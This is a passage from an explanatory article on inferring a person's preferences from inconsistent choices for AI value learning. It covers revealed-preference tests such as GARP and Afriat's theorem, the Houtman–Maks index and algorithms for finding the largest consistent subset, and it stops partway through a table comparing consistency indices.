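# Inferring a person's several preferences from inconsistent choices

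## What do choices reveal, and when are they inconsistent?

Value learning means inferring what a person values, from behaviour or other evidence, so that an AI system can act on it. In most methods, the system observes a person's choices and looks for preferences that would explain them. But people's choices are often inconsistent. If someone chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, no single ranking of the two drinks explains both choices.

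Economists studied this problem long before anyone tried to build such systems. Revealed-preference theory, which covers what choices imply about preferences, has exact tests for whether choices are consistent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Samuelson stated a first axiom in 1938, Houthakker extended it to chains of choices in 1950, Afriat found in 1967 exactly which records of purchases a utility function can explain, and Varian turned that result into practical tests in 1982. Later work addresses what to do with records that fail these tests.

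### Why behaviour serves as evidence

The argument for having machines learn people's values is that people are bad at writing them down. Nate Soares made this argument about very capable machines in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, announced in *New report* (2015). Such a machine does what it was programmed to do, which may differ from what its programmers intended. A machine that copied people's behaviour wouldn't need written values, but it could at best match the people it copied. *What is ambitious value learning?* sets the higher aim of learning a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a more capable system could do better for them than they do for themselves. Such a system has to know which parts of a person's behaviour are worth imitating.

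People often do not state what they really want, according to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022). Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared what people say they want with what they choose as evidence of their preferences. The 267 people in their analysis each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received the 13 choices and another received the instructions, and both predicted what the same person would pick from 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions' accuracy.

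That gap is small, was found in one kind of decision, and seems to come from the difficulty of writing. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write the instructions, agents given them did about as well as agents given the choices. About a quarter of the participants got better predictions from their own words than from their choices. Still, a short record of choices takes a person almost no effort and holds information that many people cannot put into a prompt.

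Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption, however. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces it to rational choice theory, which assumes that a person picks whatever maximises a utility function. Ordinary observers rely on this assumption less. In the experiments of *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants saw an agent choose a donut shop more often than the alternative, but they did not conclude that it valued donuts most. They took into account how the agent seemed to plan. Revealed-preference theory still starts from the assumption alone, because the assumption can be tested. If a person always maximises one thing, certain patterns of choice cannot occur.

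### Choices from menus

A choice observation records the option a person took and the menu or budget from which they took it. Taking salad from a menu of salad and pasta, for example, is evidence about only those two dishes. If a person chose one option when another was available, the first is *revealed preferred* to the second. A preference ordering ranks all the options from best to worst, here without ties. It *rationalises* a set of observations if the person always took the highest-ranked option on the menu.

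Suppose first that an observer has seen the person choose from every possible menu. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) recall that a single ordering explains all these choices if they satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (IIA). IIA requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from every smaller menu that contains it. If steak is the best of three dishes, it is still the best after one of the other two is removed.

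An example of inconsistent choice goes back to Luce and Raiffa in 1957. A diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but picks steak when it offers chicken, steak and frog's legs. No single ranking can put steak both below and above chicken. Yet the diner need not be confused. Amartya Sen suggested that the menu gives the diner information, because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a good steak. If so, "steak" described a different prospect on each menu, and the choices looked inconsistent because the record left out that difference.

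Real records never cover every menu, and checking IIA on a partial record can miss a conflict. For example, a person might pick tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. None of these three menus contains another, so the choices do not yet breach IIA. But they give no way to rank the drinks, and any choice from a menu of all three would create a breach. The test for partial records is therefore to look for cycles in the revealed preferences. If a chain of preferences leads from an option back to itself, no ordering without ties rationalises the choices.

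### Choices from budgets

In shopping data, the menu is everything the person could have afforded. Suppose there are two goods, with prices and quantities written as pairs. At prices (1, 2), a person buys the bundle (1, 2), one unit of the first good and two of the second, and spends 5. On another day, at prices (2, 1), they buy (2, 1) and again spend 5. On each day, they could have bought the other day's bundle for 2 + 2 = 4, but they chose the more expensive one.

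A purchased bundle is revealed preferred to another if the other cost no more at the time, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. The strict version assumes that for any bundle, there is another, as close to it as we like, that the person would prefer. Someone who passes over a cheaper bundle could therefore have afforded a slightly different one they liked more, so the bundle they bought must be better than the cheaper one, not merely as good. The theory needs some assumption of this kind because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so total indifference would rationalise any data.

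In the example, each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which is impossible for anyone who maximises a single utility function of this sort. The general rule, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict preference. Such a cycle may run through many purchases, even if any two of them are consistent with each other. A cycle with no strict preference is allowed, since the person may be indifferent between all the bundles in it.

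It is easy to see that a utility maximiser obeys GARP. Going round a forbidden cycle, utility could never rise and would have to fall at least once, and yet it would have to end where it began. Afriat's theorem adds the surprising half, that obeying GARP is also enough. In the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the following are equivalent for any finite record of purchases:

1. Some preference that meets the "nearby bundle" assumption rationalises the record.
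2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase t, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t. Here pₜ stands for the prices and xₜ for the bundle at purchase t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the record.

In these inequalities, each uₜ is a candidate for the utility of bundle t, and λₜ converts money into utility at that purchase. In the two-budget example, each unchosen bundle was cheaper by 1, so the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λs must be positive. For longer records, a computer can check whether the inequalities have a solution by linear programming, a standard and fast method.

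So GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies about a finite set of purchases. No increasing utility function fits a record that violates it, and at least one fits any record that satisfies it. Economists often assume that utility is also concave, which means roughly that a person favours mixtures over extremes. Purchases of this kind can never count against that assumption, because if any increasing utility function explains them, a concave one does too.

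### What consistent choices leave open

An observer still doesn't learn very much from a record of choices that passes the test, because many different utility functions fit the same finite data (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026). Some of these functions rank the options identically and differ only in the numbers they assign. Doubling every utility, or squaring them all if they are positive, doesn't change any choice between sure things. Such choices therefore fix at most a ranking of the options, not how much better one is than another.

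A ranking also leaves out reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can rank "vaccinated" above "not vaccinated" and "healthy" above "ill", but it can't represent that she wants the first because of the second. An assistant given only the ranking could not infer that Miriam should lose interest in the vaccine if it stopped working.

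Choices can also leave gaps in the ranking. In a variant of the budget example, the person buys more of whichever good is cheaper, choosing (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 5, and the other bundle would have cost 7. The person could not afford the alternative on either day, so the choices don't conflict, but they also don't show which bundle the person prefers.

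*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) shows how misleading this can be in real data. In the grocery purchases of 480 American households, two households' pooled choices had an average 99% chance of satisfying GARP, as if nearly everyone shared the same tastes. The average fell to 37% when the choices also had to be consistent with those of other households in the same group. The pairs had looked alike largely because their budgets left few opportunities for their choices to conflict.

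Some values never come up in any choice. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never faced a choice that would show it.

### How often people fail the test

People usually fail GARP when the record of their choices is long. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 budget choices, dividing tokens between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. Only 20 people (13%) satisfied GARP perfectly. One small slip in the 50 choices is enough to fail the test.

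Shopping data can look much worse. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) studied the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households and estimated their average efficiency at about 0.51, which means roughly that the households behaved as if they wasted half their budgets. Earlier studies of grocery data had found 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the difference to their longer records, since they kept daily purchases separate while the earlier studies added them up by month. That is plausible, but about 98% of the prices they needed were missing, because a household buys only a few products on any day. They filled the gaps with random draws from other prices for the same item, and some of the apparent waste may come from those draws. They respond to the general worry about artefacts by noting that the measure varies with how stressed and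 worried people say they are, which noise alone should not do. This is a fair argument that the measure reflects something real about the households, but it is weaker support for the 0.51 estimate.

People may also choose differently when they see the same options again. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had people choose between pairs of app screens, then later invited them back to explain their choices on the pairs that had divided the group most evenly. The 13 who returned changed about 7% of these choices. They could see their earlier answers, so they might well have switched more often without the reminder.

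### Ten lunches

In a small invented example of the difficulty, a shift worker orders lunch ten times, six at midday and four in the evening on late shifts. An assistant records the menu and the choice but not the hour.

| Menu | Choice | Times | Hour (not in the assistant's record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| salad, pasta | salad | 2 | midday |
| pasta, burger | pasta | 2 | midday |
| salad, burger | salad | 2 | midday |
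| salad, burger | burger | 1 | evening |
| pasta, burger | burger | 1 | evening |
| salad, pasta | pasta | 1 | evening |
| salad, pasta, burger | burger | 1 | evening |

No single ordering explains all ten choices. The worker took salad over pasta twice and pasta over salad once, so ranking salad higher gets one of these choices wrong and ranking pasta higher gets two wrong. The same is true of pasta and burger, and of salad and burger. The worker also chose the burger from the menu of three dishes. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), they should then choose it over each of the other dishes alone, but in the midday choices they never do.

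The choices make sense once the hours are added back. Every midday choice fits the ordering salad, pasta, burger, and every evening choice fits the reverse. The hour is a *context*, a circumstance that may decide which ordering is active, but the assistant does not have this information.

### Error, or more than one preference

Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, separates two explanations for a record like this. The first is *choice error*, where the person makes a choice that does not maximise any preference they hold. For example, De Font-Reaulx's Ben wants tuna but takes a can of anchovies by mistake. On this explanation, the worker prefers salad to pasta and pasta to burgers, and made four mistakes. The second is *preference heterogeneity*, where the data reflect more than one preference ordering, within one person or across people. On this explanation,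 the worker may have made no mistakes.

An analyst who suspects that inconsistent choices reflect error looks for the maximum consistent subset, which is the largest set of choices that one ordering can explain, and sets the rest aside. If the analyst suspects heterogeneity instead, they look for multiple rationales, a set of orderings such that every choice is best under at least one of them.

People are inattentive, and whoever records their choices also makes mistakes. But Liang cites a study by Einav and others in which having the same attitude to risk across six financial domains could explain the choices of only about 30% of people. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the choices of the other 70%.

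A violation of GARP can occur because a person overspent or because their tastes changed, and the purchases alone may not show which. Crawford and Pless illustrate this by drawing the same pair of conflicting purchases twice, once for a shopper with fixed tastes who overspends, and once for a shopper who buys optimally but whose tastes change between purchases. They use the overspending explanation for their measurements because it relies on prices and quantities, which are observable, while a change of taste is not. That is a good practical reason, but it isn't evidence that the households' tastes stayed fixed.

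The two readings call for nearly opposite behaviour from an assistant. If the burgers were slips, the assistant helps by steering the worker back to salad at any hour. If the worker wants something different in the evening, the same steering overrides a real preference on every late shift, and it would be more useful to learn what separates the burger days from the salad days. The readings also lead to different predictions. Liang expects inconsistency that comes from several preferences to persist in future choices, while inconsistency from error should be haphazard. An assistant that attributes the burgers to error therefore has no reason to expect another one on the next late shift.

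## How is the largest consistent set of choices found?

An analyst who attributes inconsistent choices to error has to decide which choices to set aside. Discarding choices loses evidence, so analysts usually discard as few as possible. The remaining choices form the *maximum consistent subset*, the largest set of a person's observed choices that one ordering or utility function can rationalise. Economists call the share of observed choices in this subset the *Houtman–Maks index*, which is 1 for a fully consistent record.

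In the 1960s, the economist Anthony Koo counted the largest number of periods in which a household's food purchases were consistent with one another. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, set out to find every smallest group of purchases whose removal leaves a consistent record. Their index counts all discarded choices equally, while some other indices weigh the size of a violation. However, it needs no prices or budgets, so it works for lunches as well as for shopping.

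### The best ordering for the ten lunches

Three dishes have only six possible orderings, so an assistant can find the index for the shift worker's lunches by trying all six. The table shows how many of the ten choices each ordering explains.

| Ordering, best first | Salad or pasta (3 lunches) | Pasta or burger (3) | Salad or burger (3) | All three dishes (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salad, pasta, burger | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
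| salad, burger, pasta | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| pasta, salad, burger | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| burger, salad, pasta | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| pasta, burger, salad | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| burger, pasta, salad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The ordering salad, pasta, burger explains six of the ten lunches, and no other ordering explains more than five, so the index is 0.6. Those six are the midday lunches, and the other four are the evening ones. The calculation separated the two groups without using the time of day, but only because midday lunches outnumber evening lunches and each group is internally consistent. An assistant that treats the other four as errors would miss the pattern in them.

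Trying every ordering soon becomes impractical. Ten dishes have 3,628,800 orderings, and twenty have more than two billion billion. When people choose bundles of goods within a budget, there are infinitely many bundles to rank. Practical methods therefore search for the observations to discard, then work out the ordering from the rest.

A naive search over observations is slow too. Dean and Martin (2009), in *How Consistent are your Choice Data?*, give the example of a person who made 50 choices, at most 41 of which are consistent with one another. To confirm that no larger subset is consistent, a computer would have to check every subset of 42 to 49 choices. That takes more than 655 million checks for one person.

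### Breaking every cycle

A better approach uses the cycles in the revealed preferences. The analyst draws an arrow from each chosen option to every option the person passed over. A single ordering explains all the choices exactly when the arrows form no cycle, so the largest consistent subset is what remains after discarding the fewest choices that break every cycle. The same method works for choices from budgets, except that the analyst only needs to break the cycles that GARP forbids.

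The lunches contain 22 cycles, ten of them made of two lunches and twelve made of three. One two-lunch cycle pairs a midday choice of salad over pasta with the evening choice of pasta over salad. Discarding the four evening lunches breaks all 22. To see that three would not be enough, consider these four cycles:

- salad over pasta at midday, pasta over salad in the evening
- salad over burger at midday, burger over salad in the evening
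- pasta over burger at midday, burger over pasta in the evening
- the other midday choice of pasta over burger, and the evening burger from the full menu

No lunch appears in more than one of these cycles, so breaking them all takes at least four deletions. With an argument like this, we can prove that a subset is the largest without checking every alternative.

Houtman and Maks turned the search for deletions into a procedure that a computer could follow. They worked with shopping data and a slightly stricter axiom than GARP, which rules out all cycles between different bundles. Each purchase is a point, with arrows to the purchases it is revealed preferred to. The computer then proceeds as follows:

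1. Set aside every point that lies on no cycle. These purchases are safe to keep.
2. Pick one of the remaining points and consider two cases, one that discards the purchase and one that keeps it.
3. In the case that keeps it, remove the point from the drawing, but connect every point that had an arrow to it directly to every point that it had an arrow to. This preserves the cycles that ran through it. If some point now has an arrow to itself, discard that purchase, because the computer has decided to keep every other purchase in its cycle.
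4. Repeat within each case, and abandon a case once it can no longer match the fewest deletions found so far.

Computer scientists call this approach *branch and bound*. It finds all the smallest sets of deletions, but the number of cases can double with every purchase considered.

Dean and Martin, in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, connected the problem to the *minimum set covering problem*, which operations researchers had studied for decades. For example, a phone company might need bandwidth in all 50 American states, but sellers offer it only in packages of several states. The company wants the cheapest collection of packages that covers every state. For choices, cycles take the place of states and observations take the place of packages. Discarding an observation "covers" every cycle it belongs to, and each observation has weight 1, so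 the goal is to discard the fewest observations that together cover every cycle.

Analysts could therefore use existing software. In a 2009 paper, Dean and Martin first listed the cycles, leaving out any that contained a shorter one, and then passed the covering problem to a standard solver. They tested the method on an experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 93 people each divided tokens between two accounts 50 times. For six of these people, Choi and colleagues had not found the exact index and could report only lower bounds of 30 to 34 consistent choices. Dean and Martin solved each case in about a tenth of a second or less, and the true numbers were 35 to 45. One person's figure rose from 31 to 43, so Choi and colleagues' slower method had made some people look much less consistent than they were.

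This method's main weakness is that it has to list the cycles first, and a long record with many violations can contain an enormous number of them.

### Why no method is fast on every record

Checking whether a whole record satisfies GARP is fast, even for long records, but finding the largest part that satisfies it is *NP-hard*. This roughly means that a fast method for finding it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked fast. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size (*polynomial time*).

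Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, proved this by showing that a known hard problem is a special case. Suppose a host wants to invite as many people as possible, but no two who have quarrelled. This is the *independent set problem*, which is NP-hard. The proof turns any guest list into shopping data:

1. Create one good and one purchase for each potential guest. Each purchase consists of one unit of that guest's own good, at a price of 1.
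2. If two guests have quarrelled, make each one's good almost free at the other's purchase. Each bundle then cost less than the other when the shopper bought it, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other, and the two purchases conflict.
3. If two guests have not quarrelled, set the price of each one's good at 2 in the other's purchase. Neither bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so the purchases do not conflict.

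A set of purchases is now consistent exactly when no two of the corresponding guests have quarrelled. A fast method for finding the largest consistent subset of any record could therefore also quickly find the largest group of guests on any list in which no two have quarrelled.

Cherchye and colleagues also showed that approximation is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a consistent subset at least half as large as the largest one, and the same holds for a tenth or any other fixed fraction. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has proved or disproved it. Both hardness results assume only that P ≠ NP.

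These results concern the worst case. The guest-list construction needs a separate good for every purchase and prices chosen to make the problem hard. It doesn't show that the problem is hard for records with two goods or for real shoppers' records. Exact methods are now fast enough for most experiments.

### From conflicting pairs to integer programmes

*Consistent Subsets* (Heufer and Hjertstrand, 2014) offers two methods, one of them only for data with two goods. With two goods, a record that violates GARP always contains two purchases that conflict directly, so longer cycles need no separate check. The computer links every conflicting pair, discards the purchase with the most links, and repeats until no links remain. If two linked purchases tie for the most links, it discards one that is the only remaining conflict of some other purchase. This rule took at most 0.4 seconds for each of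 the 93 people in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. In rare cases it discards too many purchases, so it guarantees only a lower bound on the size of the largest consistent set.

Their other method works for any number of goods and gives an exact answer. It is a *mixed-integer programme*, a problem in which a computer maximises a total subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. For each purchase i, there is a variable vᵢ that equals 1 if the analyst keeps the purchase, and a number Uᵢ that stands for the utility of its bundle. For each pair of purchases, another 0-or-1 variable records whether Uᵢ is at least Uⱼ. The inequalities then enforce two rules for every purchase i that the analyst keeps:

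- If bundle j cost no more than bundle i at the time of purchase i, then Uᵢ ≥ Uⱼ.
- If bundle j cost less, then Uᵢ > Uⱼ.

The computer maximises the number of purchases kept, which took at most 3.3 seconds per person on the same data. In *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, Demuynck and Rehbeck (2021) developed programmes of this kind for several indices and solved each in under three seconds on data from published experiments.

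Longer records cause two difficulties. The first is size, since a record of 1,000 purchases needs about a million variables for the pairs. The second is that the solver can skip few branches of its search. A solver starts with an easy version of the problem that allows fractions, such as keeping nine-tenths of a purchase, and the answer is an upper bound on the true one. It can then skip any branch whose upper bound is no better than a solution it already has. Demuynck and Rehbeck's programme uses a large constant to switch off the rules for discarded purchases, so discarding even a tenth of a purchase may switch off its rules almost entirely. The solver can then keep nine-tenths of each of two conflicting purchases, which makes the upper bounds too high.

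### One number for each purchase

*Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) addresses both difficulties. It starts from Afriat's inequalities, which use a utility uₜ and a conversion rate λₜ for each purchase, and proves that a test of consistency doesn't need the rates. The test depends only on whether each bundle cost less than, the same as or more than the one the person bought.

Their test gives each of the n purchases a single number φᵢ. For every pair of purchases i and j, these numbers must satisfy one *difference constraint*, an upper limit on how far φⱼ can exceed φᵢ. Costs are at the prices of purchase i:

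- If bundle j cost less than bundle i, then φⱼ − φᵢ ≤ −1/(n + 1).
- If the two cost the same, then φⱼ − φᵢ ≤ 0.
- If bundle j cost more, then φⱼ − φᵢ ≤ n/(n + 1).

The record satisfies GARP exactly when such numbers exist. When the constraints around any cycle of purchases are added up, the φs cancel and leave zero on the left, so the limits on the right must add up to at least zero. In a cycle that GARP forbids, every limit is zero or negative and at least one is negative, so no numbers can work. Any other cycle with a negative limit must also include a step to a bundle that the person could not afford. That step contributes n/(n + 1), and the remaining steps, at most n − 1, can subtract no more than (n − 1)/(n + 1) in total, so the sum is positive. By a standard theorem about networks, suitable numbers exist whenever no cycle has a negative total.

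In the two-budget example from the previous section, the person bought (1, 2) on one day and (2, 1) on another, and each day the other bundle was cheaper. With n = 2, the test's constraints are φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −1/3 and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −1/3. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2/3, which is impossible. Discarding either purchase removes the conflict, so the index is 0.5.

To find the largest consistent subset, He and Hu give each purchase a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the purchase is kept and 0 if it is discarded. The constraints of purchase i apply only if xᵢ = 1. For each pair of purchases, they then work out the tightest linear inequalities that permit every valid combination. For two purchases that conflict directly, one of these inequalities is xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1, which prevents a solver that allows fractions from setting both variables to 0.9. The programme has one xᵢ and one φ for each purchase and needs no large constants.

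He and Hu compared their programme with Demuynck and Rehbeck's on simulated records of 200, 500 and 1,000 purchases, with two or five goods. They set a limit of one hour per record. Some simulated shoppers had stable tastes and aimed to spend three-quarters of their budget on one good, with random deviations. Others divided their budgets at random.

He and Hu's programme solved 159 of the 179 records, compared with 101 for the older one. It solved all 119 records from the noisy but stable shoppers in an average of 33 seconds, while the older programme averaged 1,405 seconds. These averages understate the improvement, because the older programme ran out of time on every record of 1,000 purchases and each of those runs counts as only one hour.

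In the comparison, the older programme also gave a wrong answer for one record of 500 purchases. It reported a consistent subset of 487, but those purchases violated GARP, and the true maximum was 486. The programme uses a very small constant to distinguish "cheaper" from "equally expensive", and in this case the constant was smaller than the solver's error tolerance. He and Hu left this record out of the averages for both methods.

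Random choices remain hard to solve when there are more goods and the records are long. With two goods, He and Hu's programme solved every random record, including those with 1,000 purchases. With five goods, it solved all ten records of 200 purchases but none of the 20 longer ones. At 500 purchases, its upper bound was on average about 5% above the size of the best subset it had found. At 1,000 purchases, the bound was more than twice that size, so the true index is very uncertain.

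These results are mostly encouraging for a system that learns from people. Laboratory records of 50 choices could already be solved in seconds, and the new method can solve much longer records exactly, as long as the choices are not close to random. He and Hu also adapt it to choices from finite menus of bundles. When a record is too long or too inconsistent to solve exactly, a system can still report the best subset found and the upper bound.

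### When several subsets tie

Even an exact answer may not be unique. In the two-budget example, discarding either purchase leaves a single purchase, which is consistent on its own. Keeping the first suggests that the person prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), and keeping the second suggests the reverse. The index is 0.5 either way. A standard solver returns one of the tied subsets, and which one can depend, for example, on the order of the data.

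The lunches are only one choice away from a tie. If the worker ordered a burger from the full menu on one more evening, the orderings "salad, pasta, burger" and "burger, salad, pasta" would each explain six of the eleven lunches. An assistant would then have no basis in the data for choosing between an ordering that ranks the burger last and one that ranks it first.

Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, propose reporting only what the best explanations have in common. For the Houtman–Maks index, one bundle is *robustly preferred* to another if every best-fitting utility function ranks it at least as high. In the eleven-lunch example, both of the best orderings put salad above pasta, so the assistant would report that ranking but not say where the burger ranks.

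A partial ranking can still be useful. Chen and colleagues used this approach with supermarket data to estimate how much more of other drinks American households would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda. The Houtman–Maks index gave broadly the same answer as two indices that weigh the size of violations, though one of the two gave narrower ranges.

A learner can find the rankings that all the tied subsets share without listing every subset. It solves the problem again while requiring the opposite ranking of two options. If fewer choices can then be explained, every best-fitting ordering includes the original ranking, and the size of the drop shows how much evidence supports it. In the original ten lunches, requiring pasta above salad lowers the best total from six to five, and so does requiring the burger above salad or above pasta. Each part of the winning ranking therefore has a margin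 of one lunch. Reporting these margins along with the shared rankings would convey the learner's uncertainty much better than the index alone.

Robust preferences can all be wrong if the person has two orderings, because they are robust only among explanations that assume a single ordering. In the eleven-lunch example, both of the best orderings rank salad above pasta, yet the worker prefers pasta to salad in the evening.

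### When a tiny change moves the index

The Houtman–Maks index can also jump when the data barely change. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a shopper buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. (2, 5) would have cost 9 at the first prices, and (4, 4) would have cost 12 at the second. The shopper could therefore have afforded the other bundle both times, once with money to spare, so the record violates GARP and its index is 0.5.

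Suppose the first purchase was (3.99, 4.02) instead. It still costs 12 at the first prices, but at the second prices it costs 12.03, which is just over budget. The violation disappears and the index rises to 1. A rounding error in the recorded quantities could have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues prove that no index can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only to records that satisfy GARP. The Houtman–Maks index detects every violation, however slight, so a small change in the data can make it jump. An analyst with imprecise data can at least vary the quantities within the likely measurement error and see whether the index changes.

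### What random choice would score

Even random choices are partly consistent, so an index of 0.8 is not as high as it may sound. With many pairs of budgets, a person cannot contradict themselves whatever they choose, and the calculation picks out whichever choices happen to fit together. In He and Hu's simulations, 52% of 200 random choices between two goods were consistent with a single utility function.

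Analysts compare a person's index with the index of simulated people who choose at random from the same budgets. The idea is usually credited to the economist Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 used random choices to judge how demanding a consistency test is. It was hard to apply to the Houtman–Maks index at first because the index takes longest to compute for random choices, so Choi and colleagues had no such benchmark. Dean and Martin later used their faster method to simulate 25,000 random choosers for Choi and colleagues' experiment.

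The benchmark depends heavily on the record. The table gives average indices from He and Hu's simulations. For shoppers with stable tastes, it shows results from the noisier of the two settings.

| Purchases | Goods | Random choices | Stable tastes with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 5 | at least 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
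| 1,000 | 5 | at least 0.14 | 0.88 |

Both kinds of shopper score lower on longer records, because each new purchase may conflict with earlier ones. With two goods, the index for shoppers with stable tastes falls from 0.95 to 0.83 as the record grows from 200 to 1,000 purchases, even though their tastes and the amount of noise stay the same. A lower index alone therefore doesn't show that a person with a longer record is less consistent.

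Random choices can score very well on short records. *Consistent subsets* (Demetry and Hjertstrand, 2023) gives an example of 20 purchases with an index of 0.75. The median for random choices from the same budgets was 0.80, and a quarter of the random records scored 0.75 or less. The example's score is therefore within the normal range for random choice and can't be used to distinguish it from random behaviour, although Demetry and Hjertstrand suggest that the example is slightly more irrational.

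Most people in the experiment by Choi and colleagues did much better than that. Demetry and Hjertstrand found that 77 of the 93 had at least 45 consistent choices out of 50. Six people scored no higher than the best of 1,000 random records made for their own budgets, and Demetry and Hjertstrand take this as a possible reason to doubt that their choices were rational. However, this comparison is very strict, because someone who only matches the best of 1,000 random choosers has still done better than nearly all of them.

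A low score doesn't show that someone chose at random either. A count of all 1,536 possible ways to choose from the shift worker's ten menus shows that the worker's index of 0.6 is the lowest possible, even though two orderings, one for midday and one for the evening, explain every lunch. Someone who picked dishes at random would average about 0.69 and would score higher than the worker about 65% of the time.

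## Do other ways of repairing inconsistent choices give the same answer?

Deletion counts every discarded choice equally, so it can remove as many observations from a shopper who passes over a saving of one cent as from one who passes over a saving of half the budget. Economists have proposed several other repairs, most of which account for the size of a mistake. These methods tend to identify the same people as inconsistent, but they can lead to different conclusions about what a person prefers.

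All of these repairs deal with the same cycles. Deleting a choice removes every arrow from the chosen option to the options the person passed over. Most alternatives remove only some of a choice's arrows and keep the rest as evidence.

### Ignoring small savings

The most common score for shopping data is the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. It ignores any revealed preference in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper. For a number e between 0 and 1, buying bundle xₜ at prices pₜ counts as evidence that the shopper prefers xₜ to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ. With e = 0.9, for example, xₛ must have been at least 10% cheaper than xₜ at those prices. The CCEI is the largest e at which the remaining revealed preferences satisfy GARP.

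In the two-budget example, the shopper spent 5 each day and could have bought the other day's bundle for 4. The two purchases conflict as long as e is above 0.8. At 0.8, the shrunken budget of 4 equals the price of the other bundle, so neither preference is strict and GARP allows the cycle. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, and economists would say that the shopper wasted up to a fifth of the budget.

One value of e applies to the whole record, so the worst violation determines the score. Someone with 49 sensible purchases and one very bad one can score as low as someone who is careless all the time. Varian suggested giving each purchase its own eₜ and keeping these as close to 1 as possible. He summarised them by the smallest eₜ, which one bad purchase can still lower. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, average the cuts instead. In the two-budget example, cutting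 one budget by just over a fifth is enough, so the average cut is about 0.1.

### Counting the money

The *money pump index*, from Echenique, Lee and Shum's *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, is the amount a trader could extract from an inconsistent shopper. In the two-budget example, the trader buys each bundle on the day when it costs 4 and sells it to the shopper at the other day's prices for 5. The profit is 2 on total spending of 10, or 0.2. When a record contains many cycles, analysts usually report an average over them. Echenique and colleagues found many violations in households' food purchases, but most were small, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational.

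The money pump index measures cycles without breaking them, so it doesn't produce a preference ordering. Dean and Martin's *minimum cost index* breaks them by removing arrows. Removing the arrow from purchase i to bundle j costs pᵢ·(xᵢ − xⱼ), the amount the shopper would have saved by buying bundle j instead. The index is the lowest total cost of breaking every cycle, divided by total spending. In the two-budget example, removing either arrow costs 1 and total spending is 10, so the index is 0.1.

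In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) use two imaginary shoppers to show why the amounts of money matter. Both have 10 to spend each time, and both buy quantities (3, 1) of two goods at prices (3, 1). At prices (2, 2), shopper A buys (1, 4) and shopper B buys (2, 3). Each shopper's two purchases conflict, because each time the bundle they bought on the other occasion would have cost less. By buying that bundle instead, A could have saved 3 at the first prices and 2 at the second, while B could have saved 1 and 2.

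The table compares the scores for these shoppers, the two-budget example and the "exact tie" from the previous section, where a shopper bought (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). A fully consistent record scores 1 on the first two rows and 0 on the others.

| Score | Two-budget example | Shopper A | Shopper B | Exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
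| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
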